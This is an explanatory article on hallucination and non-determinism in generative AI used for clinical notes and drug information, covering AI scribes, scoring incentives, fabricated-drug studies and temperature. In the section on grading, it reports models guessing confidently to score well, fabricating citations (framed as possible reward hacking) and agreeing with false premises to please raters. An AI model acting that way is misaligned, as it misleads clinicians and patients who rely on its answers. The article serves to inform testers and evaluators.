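# Hallucination and Non-Determinism in Generative AI for Clinical Drafting and Drug Information

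## How language models draft clinical text and answer questions about medicines

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot run on such models. Clinicians use them largely to draft documents, such as consultation notes, referral letters and summaries of long records, and to look up information, such as the dose of a drug.

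Two faults matter to anyone who tests or approves such a tool. The first is hallucination, where a model sometimes presents a false or unsupported statement as fact. The second is non-determinism, where a model can produce different outputs from the same prompt and settings. The two often occur together, but a tool can have one without the other, and a test for one can miss the other.

### One token at a time

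Developers train a model on a very large body of text split into tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a long drug name usually takes several. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model gives a high probability to the tokens that come next in that text. Further training steers the model towards answering questions and following instructions.

The model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation with the longer text. In an invented example, an answer about rheumatoid arthritis has reached the words "take methotrexate once a", and the model gives "week" a probability of 94%, "day" 5% and everything else 1%. Weekly is correct, and daily dosing can kill. Software that always picks the most probable token writes "week" on every run, but software that picks tokens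 at random in proportion to their probabilities writes "day" on about one run in twenty. The model then continues as fluently as it would have after "week". A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less probable tokens.

No step in this loop looks up the dose. The 2023 article *Black Box Warning*, written for infectious disease specialists, explains that models learn to continue text from context and chance. Training does not reward factual correctness. If training had left "day" as the most probable token, always choosing the most probable token would give the dangerous answer every time, even though that policy sounds cautious.

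The prompt is all the text that the model receives before it begins to write. Some of it comes from the user, and some, called the system prompt, comes from the vendor or the hospital and precedes every request. The system prompt might tell the model to write under certain headings and to include only what the speakers said. Users rarely see it, so two products that run on the same model can behave quite differently without users knowing why. Where the prompt leaves a gap, the model tends to fill it with something likely. *A guide to prompt design*, written for people who build healthcare simulations, gives the example of "make a diabetes case", a request to which the model may respond by adding an irrelevant history of liver or kidney disease.

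The prompt and output together must fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once. If a hospital record is too long to fit, the software has to cut, select from or summarise it before the model receives it, and any fact lost at that stage cannot reach the draft. Nothing carries over from one conversation to the next unless the software copies the earlier text into the new prompt.

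### From conversation to signed note

An AI scribe is a product that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Speech recognition software turns the audio into a transcript, which the language model receives along with its standing instruction and, in some products, parts of the patient's record. The model drafts the note under the usual headings: chief complaint, history of the present illness, review of systems, assessment and plan. The clinician reads, corrects and signs the draft, which then becomes part of the medical record.

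The middle step involves far more than transcription. Current scribes filter out small talk and group related details, according to Medical Economics' *Take note* (2026). If a patient mentions chest pain early on, talks about family news and then mentions shortness of breath, the draft can put the two symptoms together. Many scribes also suggest billing codes and draft a summary for the patient. This selecting and rearranging makes the product useful, but it also creates opportunities for the model to add details, omit them or combine ones that don't belong together.

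Errors can arise before the language model starts drafting. If speech recognition software transcribes a patient's "fifteen" as "fifty", a draft that follows the transcript perfectly will still misstate what the patient said, and an auditor who compares the draft only with the transcript will miss the error.

Physicians are supposed to catch errors in the draft before signing it, and most vendor contracts require them to sign off on all output. But a signature does not prove that anyone read the note, and Medical Economics found no technical mechanism at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) to ensure that physicians read notes before signing them.

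Discharge letters and record summaries follow much the same path, with the written record in place of the audio.

### Two routes to an answer about a medicine

When a clinician asks a general chatbot about a drug, the model may answer using only what it learned in training. The prompt contains the question and the chatbot's standing instruction, and the model generates an answer from learned probabilities without looking up a source document. It generates any references the same way, so the cited articles may not exist.

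The other route is retrieval, in which software searches a collection of reference texts, such as product labels, guidelines or journal articles, and puts the passages it finds into the prompt. The model then writes its answer from those passages, usually with citations that the reader can open. The citations make the answer easier to check, but retrieval also adds sources of error. The search may return a passage that is out of date or about the wrong formulation, or the answer may not match the passage.

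A product's name does not show whether it retrieves documents before answering, since many general chatbots can also search the web. Someone approving a tool needs to find out whether it retrieves documents for every question, and from which collection.

### Unsupported, false, missing

The test of a scribe's draft is whether its source, the conversation or the record, supports each statement. When a model answers a question about a medicine from training alone, there is no source to compare the answer with, so the only test is whether it is true.

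In a hypothetical consultation, a woman sees her doctor about a cough and mentions in passing that she stopped taking her apixaban, a blood thinner, a week ago because of nosebleeds. Nobody brings up smoking, but the draft note lists her as a "Non-smoker". That statement is unsupported even if she has never smoked, because the doctor who signs the note certifies something that nobody established.

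The same draft does not mention the apixaban. This is an omission, a clinically relevant fact that is in the source but missing from the draft. Omissions need to be counted separately from hallucinations because they add nothing false to the text. According to Medical Economics, they are also the hardest errors for physicians to catch, since the reader has to recall what is missing rather than recognise a false sentence.

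Later the doctor asks a chatbot whether a patient with a penicillin allergy can take amoxicillin. The chatbot answers, "Yes, amoxicillin does not belong to the penicillin family." Amoxicillin is a penicillin, so the answer is false regardless of what was said in the consulting room. *Black Box Warning* reports a real case in which GPT-3.5, an early model, wrote a tidy management plan for a patient with HIV and cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection around the brain. The plan called for antiretroviral drugs immediately, although a randomized trial had shown that starting them early increases mortality in these patients.

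A draft can be faithful to its source and still contain a factual error. If a patient tells the doctor that amoxicillin is not a penicillin, a draft that records the patient as saying so is faithful to the conversation, even though amoxicillin is a penicillin. Both faithfulness and factual accuracy need checking when a model answers from retrieved passages, because it can misreport a correct passage or accurately repeat an incorrect one.

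Published definitions of hallucination tend to emphasize either faithfulness to a source or factual accuracy. A common one, quoted in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, covers content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". Medical definitions focus more on factual accuracy and harm. *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* cites one that includes misleading as well as incorrect information. The scoping review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* distinguishes factual hallucinations from those that conflict with the input or the context, and treats fabricated citations as a separate type. A vendor's "hallucination rate" is therefore hard to interpret unless the vendor says what it compared the output with.

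### Wrong is not the same as variable

Suppose a tester repeatedly asks a model how often an adult with rheumatoid arthritis takes oral methotrexate. The correct answer is once a week. The runs can have four outcomes.

| | No hallucination | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| **Same text on every run** | Right every time: "Once a week." | Wrong every time: "Once a day." |
| **Text differs between runs** | Different wording, same meaning: "Once a week" on one run, "One dose every seven days" on another | Sometimes right: "Once a week" on one run, "Once a day" on another |

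Repeatability is how closely the answers agree when the same prompt is run again under the same conditions. It is perfect across the top row. A tester who gets five identical answers knows that the tool is consistent but not yet whether it is right. A program that only compares text would flag both cells in the bottom row, although the change of wording in the left cell does no harm for this question.

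A quick trial can miss the problem in the bottom right cell, because a tester who asks only once may get a good answer. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* describes a model that was asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, the model sometimes named the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes named G12D.

### "Hallucination" or "confabulation"

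Several clinicians dislike the word "hallucination". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, point out that in psychiatry a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus, and that language models have no sensory experiences. They prefer "confabulation", the production of a false memory without intent to deceive. Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, likewise argues that "hallucination" wrongly places the error in perception. AuntMinnie's *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate?* covered an exchange of letters in which one correspondent agreed that the term is stigmatizing and "should be abandoned".

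The objection to "hallucination" as a description seems right, but "confabulation" has also picked up a narrower meaning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* reserves it for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts the software's random draws. The more recent *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* follows that usage. Under it, a model that wrongly answers "once a day" on every run is hallucinating but not confabulating. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* treats the two words as synonyms, so it is worth checking whether a reported "confabulation rate" includes consistent errors. "Hallucination" is the safer general term for now, and even Smith and colleagues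 grant that more people understand it.

### How many clinicians use these tools

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of responding US physicians had at least one AI application in their practice in early 2026, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The survey's headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Some 30% used AI to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28% used it to document billing codes, charts or visits.

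Doximity, which runs an online network for US medical professionals and offers its own AI tools, asked about scribes more directly. In its survey of November 2025 to January 2026, 29% of physicians used scribes or other voice-based documentation, up from 20% the previous spring. In the winter survey, 63% used AI in their practice, and 74% of those users did so at least daily, or a little under half of all respondents. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that daily use had passed half by November 2026 in a newer Doximity survey. Doximity surveys its own members, and it warns that the sample behind the scribe figures may not represent physicians in general.

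Adoption rates are higher when counted by institution. TechTarget's *Two-thirds of Epic hospitals have adopted ambient AI tools* reports that 62.6% of US hospitals using records software from Epic, the country's largest vendor, had adopted ambient AI, the technology behind scribes, by June 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* covers a 2026 survey in which 68% of health systems had adopted AI for clinical note-taking. These figures are consistent with Doximity's 29% because a hospital counts as an adopter even if few of its doctors use the product. At UCSF, though, 70% of physicians use a scribe.

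The best data on questions about medicines and treatment come from OpenEvidence, an AI platform for clinical information. Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues studied its use by 952,008 US clinicians, who sent about 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026 (*JAMA*, October 2026; summarised in Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there*, 2026). Monthly active users rose from 355 to 703,265. The share of questions outside the clinician's own specialty, where a wrong answer is harder to spot, ranged from 35% in some specialties to 88% in emergency medicine. The study did not check whether the answers were right, and three of its authors work for OpenEvidence.

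Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that 51.9% of the questions concerned clinical decisions. About a third of physicians' questions concerned treatment and management, and only 13.9% concerned diagnosis. Yet according to the French-language article *OpenEvidence* (2026), most published evaluations of these AI tools test diagnosis or exam questions, so their reliability on treatments and doses is largely unknown. The same article relays a warning from the *JAMA* editorial published with the study that a citation does not guarantee that the model interpreted the source correctly or that the source applies to the patient.

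## Why language models make confident false medical statements

The probabilities a model learns in training are reliable for some facts and poor for others, and the difference is partly predictable. Testers can therefore focus their questions on facts the model is likely to have learned poorly. A good answer about amoxicillin or warfarin is little evidence that the model is reliable on other drugs, because training text mentions these two so often.

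### Facts that training text rarely mentions

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most discussed explanation. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. A revised, peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Both versions begin with pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to continue text.

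Their starting point is that writing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true and half of them random falsehoods. Someone sorts the pile using only the probability that the model gives to each statement, calling it true if the probability is above a threshold. If the model's probabilities cannot separate the true statements from the false ones, the model will also produce false ones when it writes. The proof gives a minimum:

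error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − (number of valid answers ÷ number of wrong answers) − δ

The division term is tiny when a question has many possible wrong answers, such as the 364 wrong dates for a birthday. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance, and δ applies a weak version of that test to the model's probabilities. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could fit its training text better just by rescaling its probabilities.

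The minimum therefore matters most for statements that are hard to sort into correct and incorrect. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows rules, but they have no rule for inferring a birthday that was missing from their training data. Many details about medicines are similarly hard to infer. For example, a drug's name and class don't determine the colour of its 5 mg tablet or how long an opened bottle keeps.

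To estimate how many such facts a model has never seen, Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's method of counting the items seen exactly once. If a fifth of the prescriptions a new pharmacist has filled were for drugs she has handled exactly once, then roughly a fifth of her next prescriptions will be for drugs she has never handled. By the same reasoning, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

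The "about" covers some correction terms. For birthdays and a perfectly calibrated model, the full result is:

error rate ≥ share of facts seen once − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N

Here N is the number of training examples. With a 20% share, the guaranteed minimum is about 8% for a million examples and about 19% for a billion. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved an earlier version that left out prompts and the option of answering "I don't know".

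The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that the model is calibrated, and that each question has one right answer, which is random, unrelated to the answers to other questions, and can be written in only one way. Errors in the training text or several ways of stating a fact should raise the error rate. But facts about drugs are often related, so a model can sometimes work out an unseen fact from the drug's class. Developers also train models further after pretraining, before selling them, and that training disturbs calibration, as Kalai and colleagues show with OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4. The 20% figure therefore cannot be used to estimate any product's error rate. Products do still get rarely stated facts wrong more often than frequently stated ones, and Kalai and colleagues note that later experiments largely support the link between rarity, calibration and error.

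*Innovation*, a theory paper from May 2026, distinguishes the claim that a calibrated model must hallucinate at all from the claim that its hallucination rate roughly equals the probability of the facts missing from its training data. Readers tend to confuse the two. The rate claim needs stronger assumptions about how facts are distributed, and it is the one people quote when they apply the theory to a particular subject.

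Real training text covers medicines very unevenly. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted how often 653 drug names occur in the training text of OLMo-3-7B, a small model whose developers publish that text. Thirty-seven names never occur, another 21 occur fewer than ten times, and 28 occur at least a million times. Even these counts overstate the coverage, because the dialysis dose of a drug mentioned thousands of times may appear only once or twice. Testers should therefore test rare facts about common drugs as well as facts about rare drugs.

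Rarity does not explain every invented detail. Models are notorious for fabricating references, yet few titles of published articles should appear only once in the training text, because authors, journals and databases repeat them many times. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and suggest that neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles. If so, more training text alone may not prevent false citations.

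Models also repeat errors that are common in their training text. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) lists outdated text as a separate cause. When a guideline reverses its advice, decades of older articles still recommend the old treatment, so recent reversals make good test questions.

### Grading that rewards a guess

Developers train models to say "I don't know" when they have no basis for an answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage this.

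Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that abstains when unsure.

A penalty for wrong answers changes when guessing is worthwhile. If a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong answer loses L points, an answer with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p) × L on average. That is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make guessing worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the examiner sets the penalty at t/(1 − t). For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints it as 2.) The table gives the average score for answering; abstaining always scores zero.

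| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

A wrong answer about a dose may do far more harm than no answer, so the right-hand columns are closer to what a hospital wants. Published tests mostly use the first column. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors scores 5 or 6.

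Ranking models by accuracy alone can favor one that makes far more errors. Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly, got 76.8% wrong and abstained on the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and got only 20.8% wrong, because it abstained on 63.2%. By accuracy, o4-mini ranks higher, but if each correct answer earns one point and each error loses one, it scores −56 per hundred questions, against −5 for GPT-5-mini.

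The researchers then told both models that abstaining would earn nothing and that they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. Its correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right. Telling the model to always give an answer in a tool's system prompt could have the same effect.

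Judging models only by accuracy also discourages safeguards. The same team had four leading models of early 2026 answer each question twice, and withheld the answer if the two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but correct answers also fell from 71% to 61%. For GPT-5, wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14% and correct ones from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard because it reduces the number of correct answers.

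Developers often train models on human raters' preferences between answers, which further encourages confident statements. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Raters also reward agreement, which is one reason models go along with requests based on false premises.

Kalai and colleagues attribute confident false statements to both ignorance and incentives, but *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) rightly points out that they do not separate the two causes experimentally. Its design compares requests about obscure but real works with requests that have no true answer. A model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but the honest response differs, so a difference in behaviour would point to incentives rather than ignorance. The GPT-5-mini result shows that instructions and scoring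 can greatly change how often a model abstains, but it does not show how much of any model's guessing came from the scoring of past tests.

Leading models still differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in subjects including medicine. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions on which a model guessed, out of those it could not answer correctly. In November 2026 the firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort (in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*). A month earlier it had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*). The effort settings differ, so the comparison is rough, but they are unlikely to explain a gap between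 4% and 59%. Astra ranked second on the firm's general index, so a strong overall ranking is evidently a poor guide to how often a model guesses.

The rate leaves out the questions that the model got right, so a tool with a lower rate can still give more false answers. For example, a hypothetical tool that answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the other five gives about three false answers, while one that answers 60 correctly and guesses on 11% of the other 40 gives about four. A buyer should ask for separate figures for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, measured on questions like those the hospital's own staff will ask.

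### Drug names that look familiar

Drug names follow patterns, whereas the proof about rare facts assumed that facts have none. The World Health Organization standardises many name endings to show a drug's class, so "-cillin" marks a penicillin and "-ciclib" a group of cancer drugs. A pharmacist who sees an unfamiliar name ending in "-cillin" can reasonably suspect an antibiotic and will then look it up, but a model may go on to give indications and side effects without checking.

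Mo and colleagues tested this with sets of three names. They began with a real drug, such as ampicillin, for each of 653 name endings on a list from the American Medical Association. They replaced the first part of the name with a meaningless stem to make a fake drug, "dimicillin". Then they replaced the ending too, which gave a nonsense word, "dimiglimto". Web searches confirmed that none of the fake drugs existed.

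Ten models answered multiple-choice and open questions about the drugs. In the multiple-choice questions, they had to identify the drug from four options: the definition that matched the ending of its name, two definitions from unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug". In the open questions, they had to say whether the drug was effective and appropriate for treating a given condition. An AI judge decided whether the model had treated the drug as real in each open answer, and agreed with human annotators on 92.3% of 300 checked answers.

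The models accepted the fake names far more often than the nonsense words, so the ending alone was enough to trigger an answer. In the multiple-choice version, larger models made this mistake more than small ones, presumably because they had learned the endings better. Models often accepted even "tablecillin", made from an everyday word, as a drug. Other researchers had already found that models mistook Pokémon names in medication lists for medicines.

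In the open questions, two medically tuned models, Meditron3-7B and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, did worse than Qwen2.5-7B, the general model from which both were adapted. They often treated real, fake and nonsense names alike as valid medicines. The difference probably comes from the medical tuning. One plausible reason is that medical training data contain thousands of questions about drugs but hardly any about drugs that do not exist. A vendor's claim that its model is "medically trained" does not mean the model will recognise when a drug does not exist.

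The team also wanted to know how far answers about real drugs depend on the ending. For that they built a two-by-two comparison, with a real or nonsense stem and a real or nonsense ending, and recorded the probability that the model gave to the right answer in each case. These figures are invented:

| | Real ending | Nonsense ending |
|---|---|---|
| **Real stem** | ampicillin: 90% | ampiglimto: 20% |
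| **Nonsense stem** | dimicillin: 70% | dimiglimto: 10% |

The whole name raises the probability by 80 points compared with a nonsense name. The ending alone raises it by 60 points, so the ending's score is 60/80, or 0.75. The stem alone raises it by 10 points, for a score of 0.125. The remaining 0.125 comes from combining the right stem and ending, and is the best evidence that the model has learned something about ampicillin itself. Mo and colleagues averaged the scores over ten nonsense variants of each name and assigned each drug to the source whose score led by at least 0.1.

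On the multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-7B relied mainly on the ending of the name for 206 of the 653 real drugs and on the whole name for 157. For 250, it did not reliably distinguish the real drug from pure nonsense. On the open questions, it relied mainly on the whole name for 187 drugs and on the ending for 110. Meditron3-7B failed to distinguish 474 of the 653 drugs from nonsense on the open questions, mostly because it answered yes to everything. OLMo-3-7B tended to rely more on the whole name for drugs that appeared more often in its training text, though the correlation was weak (0.17 to 0.19).

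Relying on a drug name's ending often gives the right class, but it fails when two drugs share an ending and act differently. When asked about antazoline, an antihistamine used for allergic eye disease, OLMo-3-7B described a drug that constricts blood vessels, which is how naphazoline works. Its ending score for antazoline on the open questions was 2.27, meaning that nonsense stems with the same ending made the model more inclined to answer "yes" (the study's proxy for treating a drug as real) than the real name did. For seliciclib, an experimental cancer drug, the model gave the targets, trials and benefits of other "-ciclib" drugs.

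These answers are hard to spot because many contain facts about real drugs. Mo and colleagues checked each claim in 70 responses in which a model had accepted a fictitious drug. They found that 78.56% of the responses contained facts traceable to real drugs, either alone (31.42%) or mixed with fabricated ones (47.14%). A clinician who checks one sentence of such an answer may therefore find that it is true of a real drug. Because the sample included only responses that had accepted a fictitious drug, the figure doesn't measure how often models do so.

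The wording of an answer is also a poor guide to whether it is false. Doubt appeared in 1.8% of Gemini 3 Flash's answers that accepted a fake drug, 27.1% of OLMo-3-7B's and 33.6% of Meditron3-7B's. For all three models, it appeared slightly more often in answers about real drugs. When the researchers asked for explanations, the models seldom mentioned the drug-name ending that had driven the choice. Meditron3-7B picked the definition that matched the ending for 42 of 70 fake drugs, and mentioned the ending in two of those answers.

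The two-by-two scores come from three small models, because the method needs token probabilities that most commercial vendors do not release. The larger models in the study are no longer the newest, but the test is easy to repeat on any tool. The question set should include pairs of real drugs whose names have the same ending but whose uses differ, along with a few invented names.

### When a familiar name switches off "I don't know"

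Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a model as it processes text, which gives a more detailed account of why a model answers when it should abstain. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it was asked about people. They describe a circuit in which a pattern of activity that leads to "I can't answer" is on by default, and a second pattern, which responds to familiar names, suppresses it. So the model answered a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan and declined one about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers artificially switched on the familiarity pattern, the model made up an answer about Batkin.

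This mechanism fails when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Recognizing his name was apparently enough to suppress the refusal.

That experiment did not involve medicines, but it suggests testing a tool with questions about obscure details of famous drugs, such as stability in an unusual infusion fluid. These questions are harder to decline correctly than questions about invented drugs, because the drug's name is familiar. Someone who tests only with invented drugs could conclude that the tool abstains reliably and miss the cases where it is most likely to guess.

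In the drug-name study, Mo and colleagues also examined the internal activity of OLMo-3-7B. They ran the model on a nonsense name, then copied in parts of the activity from a run with a real ending, one at a time, to see which changed the answer. Information from the ending first affected the answer at the last token of the drug name, in roughly layers 2 to 10 of the model's 32, and later at the point where the model was about to answer. Copying in activity from a run with a real stem had much weaker effects.

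They then found a single direction in the model's internal activity that controlled whether it treated a fake drug as a member of that class or as non-existent. Shifting the activity one way along this direction at layer 8 switched the model's answer to "non-existent" for 84% of the fake drugs it had most firmly accepted, and shifting it the other way made the model accept 76% of those it had most firmly rejected. Using a randomly chosen direction had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that the ending causes the acceptance in that model, but a hospital cannot use this method because it requires access to the model's internals.

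Such signals are imperfect but informative. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models estimated fairly well whether their answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions were right. A model can therefore carry usable information about its own reliability and still write a confident sentence that does not reflect it.

### Words that nobody said

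An AI scribe has the conversation in its prompt, so it needs to recall few rare facts. But it still predicts likely text, and clinical notes follow strong conventions. Most new-patient notes record smoking status, so "Non-smoker" can be a likely continuation even when nobody discussed smoking. Unsupported statements should therefore be most common where a typical note contains something that the conversation did not, such as normal findings from an examination the doctor never performed, a routine denial of chest pain, or advice to return if symptoms worsen. The scribe may also replace unusual facts with more common ones. If a patient takes a common drug at an uncommon dose, the usual dose is the more likely text.

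Mishearings in the transcript are another source of false statements. Many drug names sound alike, such as hydralazine, for blood pressure, and hydroxyzine, for itching and anxiety. If the transcript contains a garbled drug name, the language model can replace it with a real drug that fits the sentence, which removes the garbling that might have alerted the reader.

Speech recognition systems can also invent whole sentences. OpenAI's Whisper, a widely used system, produces its transcript token by token, much as a language model does, and can go on producing plausible words when the recording contains none. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) ran it on recorded interviews with people with and without aphasia, a language disorder often caused by stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained entire phrases or sentences with no basis in the audio. The researchers judged 38%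 of these inventions harmful, for instance because they added violence or false personal details. Inventions were more likely when recordings had longer stretches without speech, and speakers with aphasia pause more.

The one percent rate is for short audio clips. A consultation contains many clips' worth of speech, so the risk per visit could be higher, although a product might reduce it by filtering out silence before transcription. Whisper transcribed the recordings in 2023, and current products may use other systems. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that some 30,000 clinicians used Nabla's medical scribe, which was built on Whisper and deleted the original audio. Without the recording, nobody can later establish whether a strange sentence came from the patient, the speech recognition or the language model.

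A realistic test therefore uses recorded speech, because clean typed transcripts would miss every speech recognition error. Actors can record consultations with long pauses, a patient with slurred speech, an interpreter, a crying child and several drugs with similar names.

### Failures of reasoning or gaps in knowledge

In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on seven tasks. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced hallucinations in most comparisons. Physicians examined the hallucinations that remained and attributed 64% to 72% of them to failures of causal or temporal reasoning, such as putting events in the wrong order, and the rest to gaps in knowledge.

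If that proportion holds generally, adding reference texts would fix only a minority of errors, but it may not hold. It depends on the tasks, since a test made up of diagnostic puzzles and patient timelines will find more reasoning errors than a list of questions about tablet strengths, which will mostly find missing facts. It also depends on judging the cause of an error from the text of the answer, which can be misleading. The antazoline answer reads like coherent reasoning from a mistaken fact. Only the comparison with altered names revealed that the model had probably relied on the ending of the drug's name, which is neither simply a missing fact nor an error in logic.

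The claim is most convincing for summaries of long records, where the prompt contains every fact and the model must work out the order of events. A model might report a drug as current although a later entry records that it was stopped, and a reference book would not prevent that error. For questions about doses, interactions and formulations, rare or confused facts seem the more likely cause of errors, but no study here has measured how many errors come from each cause.

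Both lines of work give reason not to accept medical tuning as evidence of reliability. In Kim and colleagues' tests, general-purpose models gave hallucination-free responses in a median of 76.6% of cases, compared with 51.3% for models specialised in medicine. The specialised models were mostly smaller, so size may account for part of the difference.

### Whether hallucination is unavoidable

Vendors sometimes say that all language models hallucinate and that no one can prevent it. The strongest support for this claim is a mathematical paper, *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu et al., 2024), whose theorems Cossio summarises. The proof starts with a list of every version of a model as its training proceeds and a list of every possible question. It then defines a set of "correct" answers so that the answer to the first question differs from the first version's answer, the answer to the second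 differs from the second version's, and so on. Every version is therefore wrong at least once. An extension of the argument makes every version wrong on infinitely many questions.

The theorem holds for any model that a computer can run, but it has less bearing on medicine than its title suggests. The proof's correct answers are constructed to contradict the model, not taken from pharmacology. The theorem gives no error rate and identifies no question that a clinician might ask. It also allows each question only one correct output, so an honest "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless it is that output, although few clinicians would call it one.

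A model can avoid hallucinating if it is allowed to abstain. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that has a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, provided that the database is right. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary for general readers, says that hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain". The minimum error rate that Kalai and colleagues derive applies to calibrated models, and a model that abstains whenever it might be wrong is not calibrated in their sense.

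*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that incentives can change the style of a model's output but that hallucination remains unavoidable, because the model only computes the next token and never chooses between answering and withholding an answer. This description of the mechanism is correct, but the conclusion does not follow, because "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, and training or instructions can make it more probable. GPT-5-mini's abstentions on SimpleQA fell from 63.2% to 1.5% after a change of instructions, which shows that instructions can affect how often a model answers as well as its style.

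GPT-5-mini declined most of the SimpleQA questions under ordinary instructions but still got a fifth of them wrong, so it did not reliably decline the questions it would get wrong. Kalai and colleagues also concede that search does not fully solve the problem, because selecting models for accuracy still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing conclusive. A hospital could bring false answers about medicines close to zero by restricting a tool to questions that its formulary answers directly, but the tool would then decline many of the unusual questions for which clinicians most want help.

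## Why the same prompt can produce different answers

A model can answer a question correctly and then give a different answer to the same question a minute later. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the software picks tokens partly at random. The rest comes from rounding in the server's arithmetic and from changes to the model, the reference texts or the software around them. Lowering the temperature setting reduces only the variation from random token selection.

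### Deliberate randomness

Before it produces probabilities, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, which can be any number. The software turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

probability of token i = exp(sᵢ/T) ÷ sum of exp(sⱼ/T) over all tokens j

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Dividing the scores by a small T widens the gaps between them, so the highest-scoring token gets a larger share of the probability.

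Suppose three candidate doses score 2.0, 1.5 and 0, and every other token scores too low to matter.

| Temperature | Dose A (score 2.0) | Dose B (score 1.5) | Dose C (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 36% | 17% |
| 1 | 57% | 35% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 92% | 8% | almost 0 |
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The formula does not work at T = 0 because it would require dividing by zero. Software treats that setting as an instruction to always choose the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding.

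The model ranks the doses in the same order at every temperature. A low temperature therefore helps if dose A is correct, but if dose B is correct, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 cuts the share of correct answers from 35% to 8%. When researchers at Mount Sinai tested prompts containing invented clinical details, setting the temperature to zero did not significantly reduce hallucinations.

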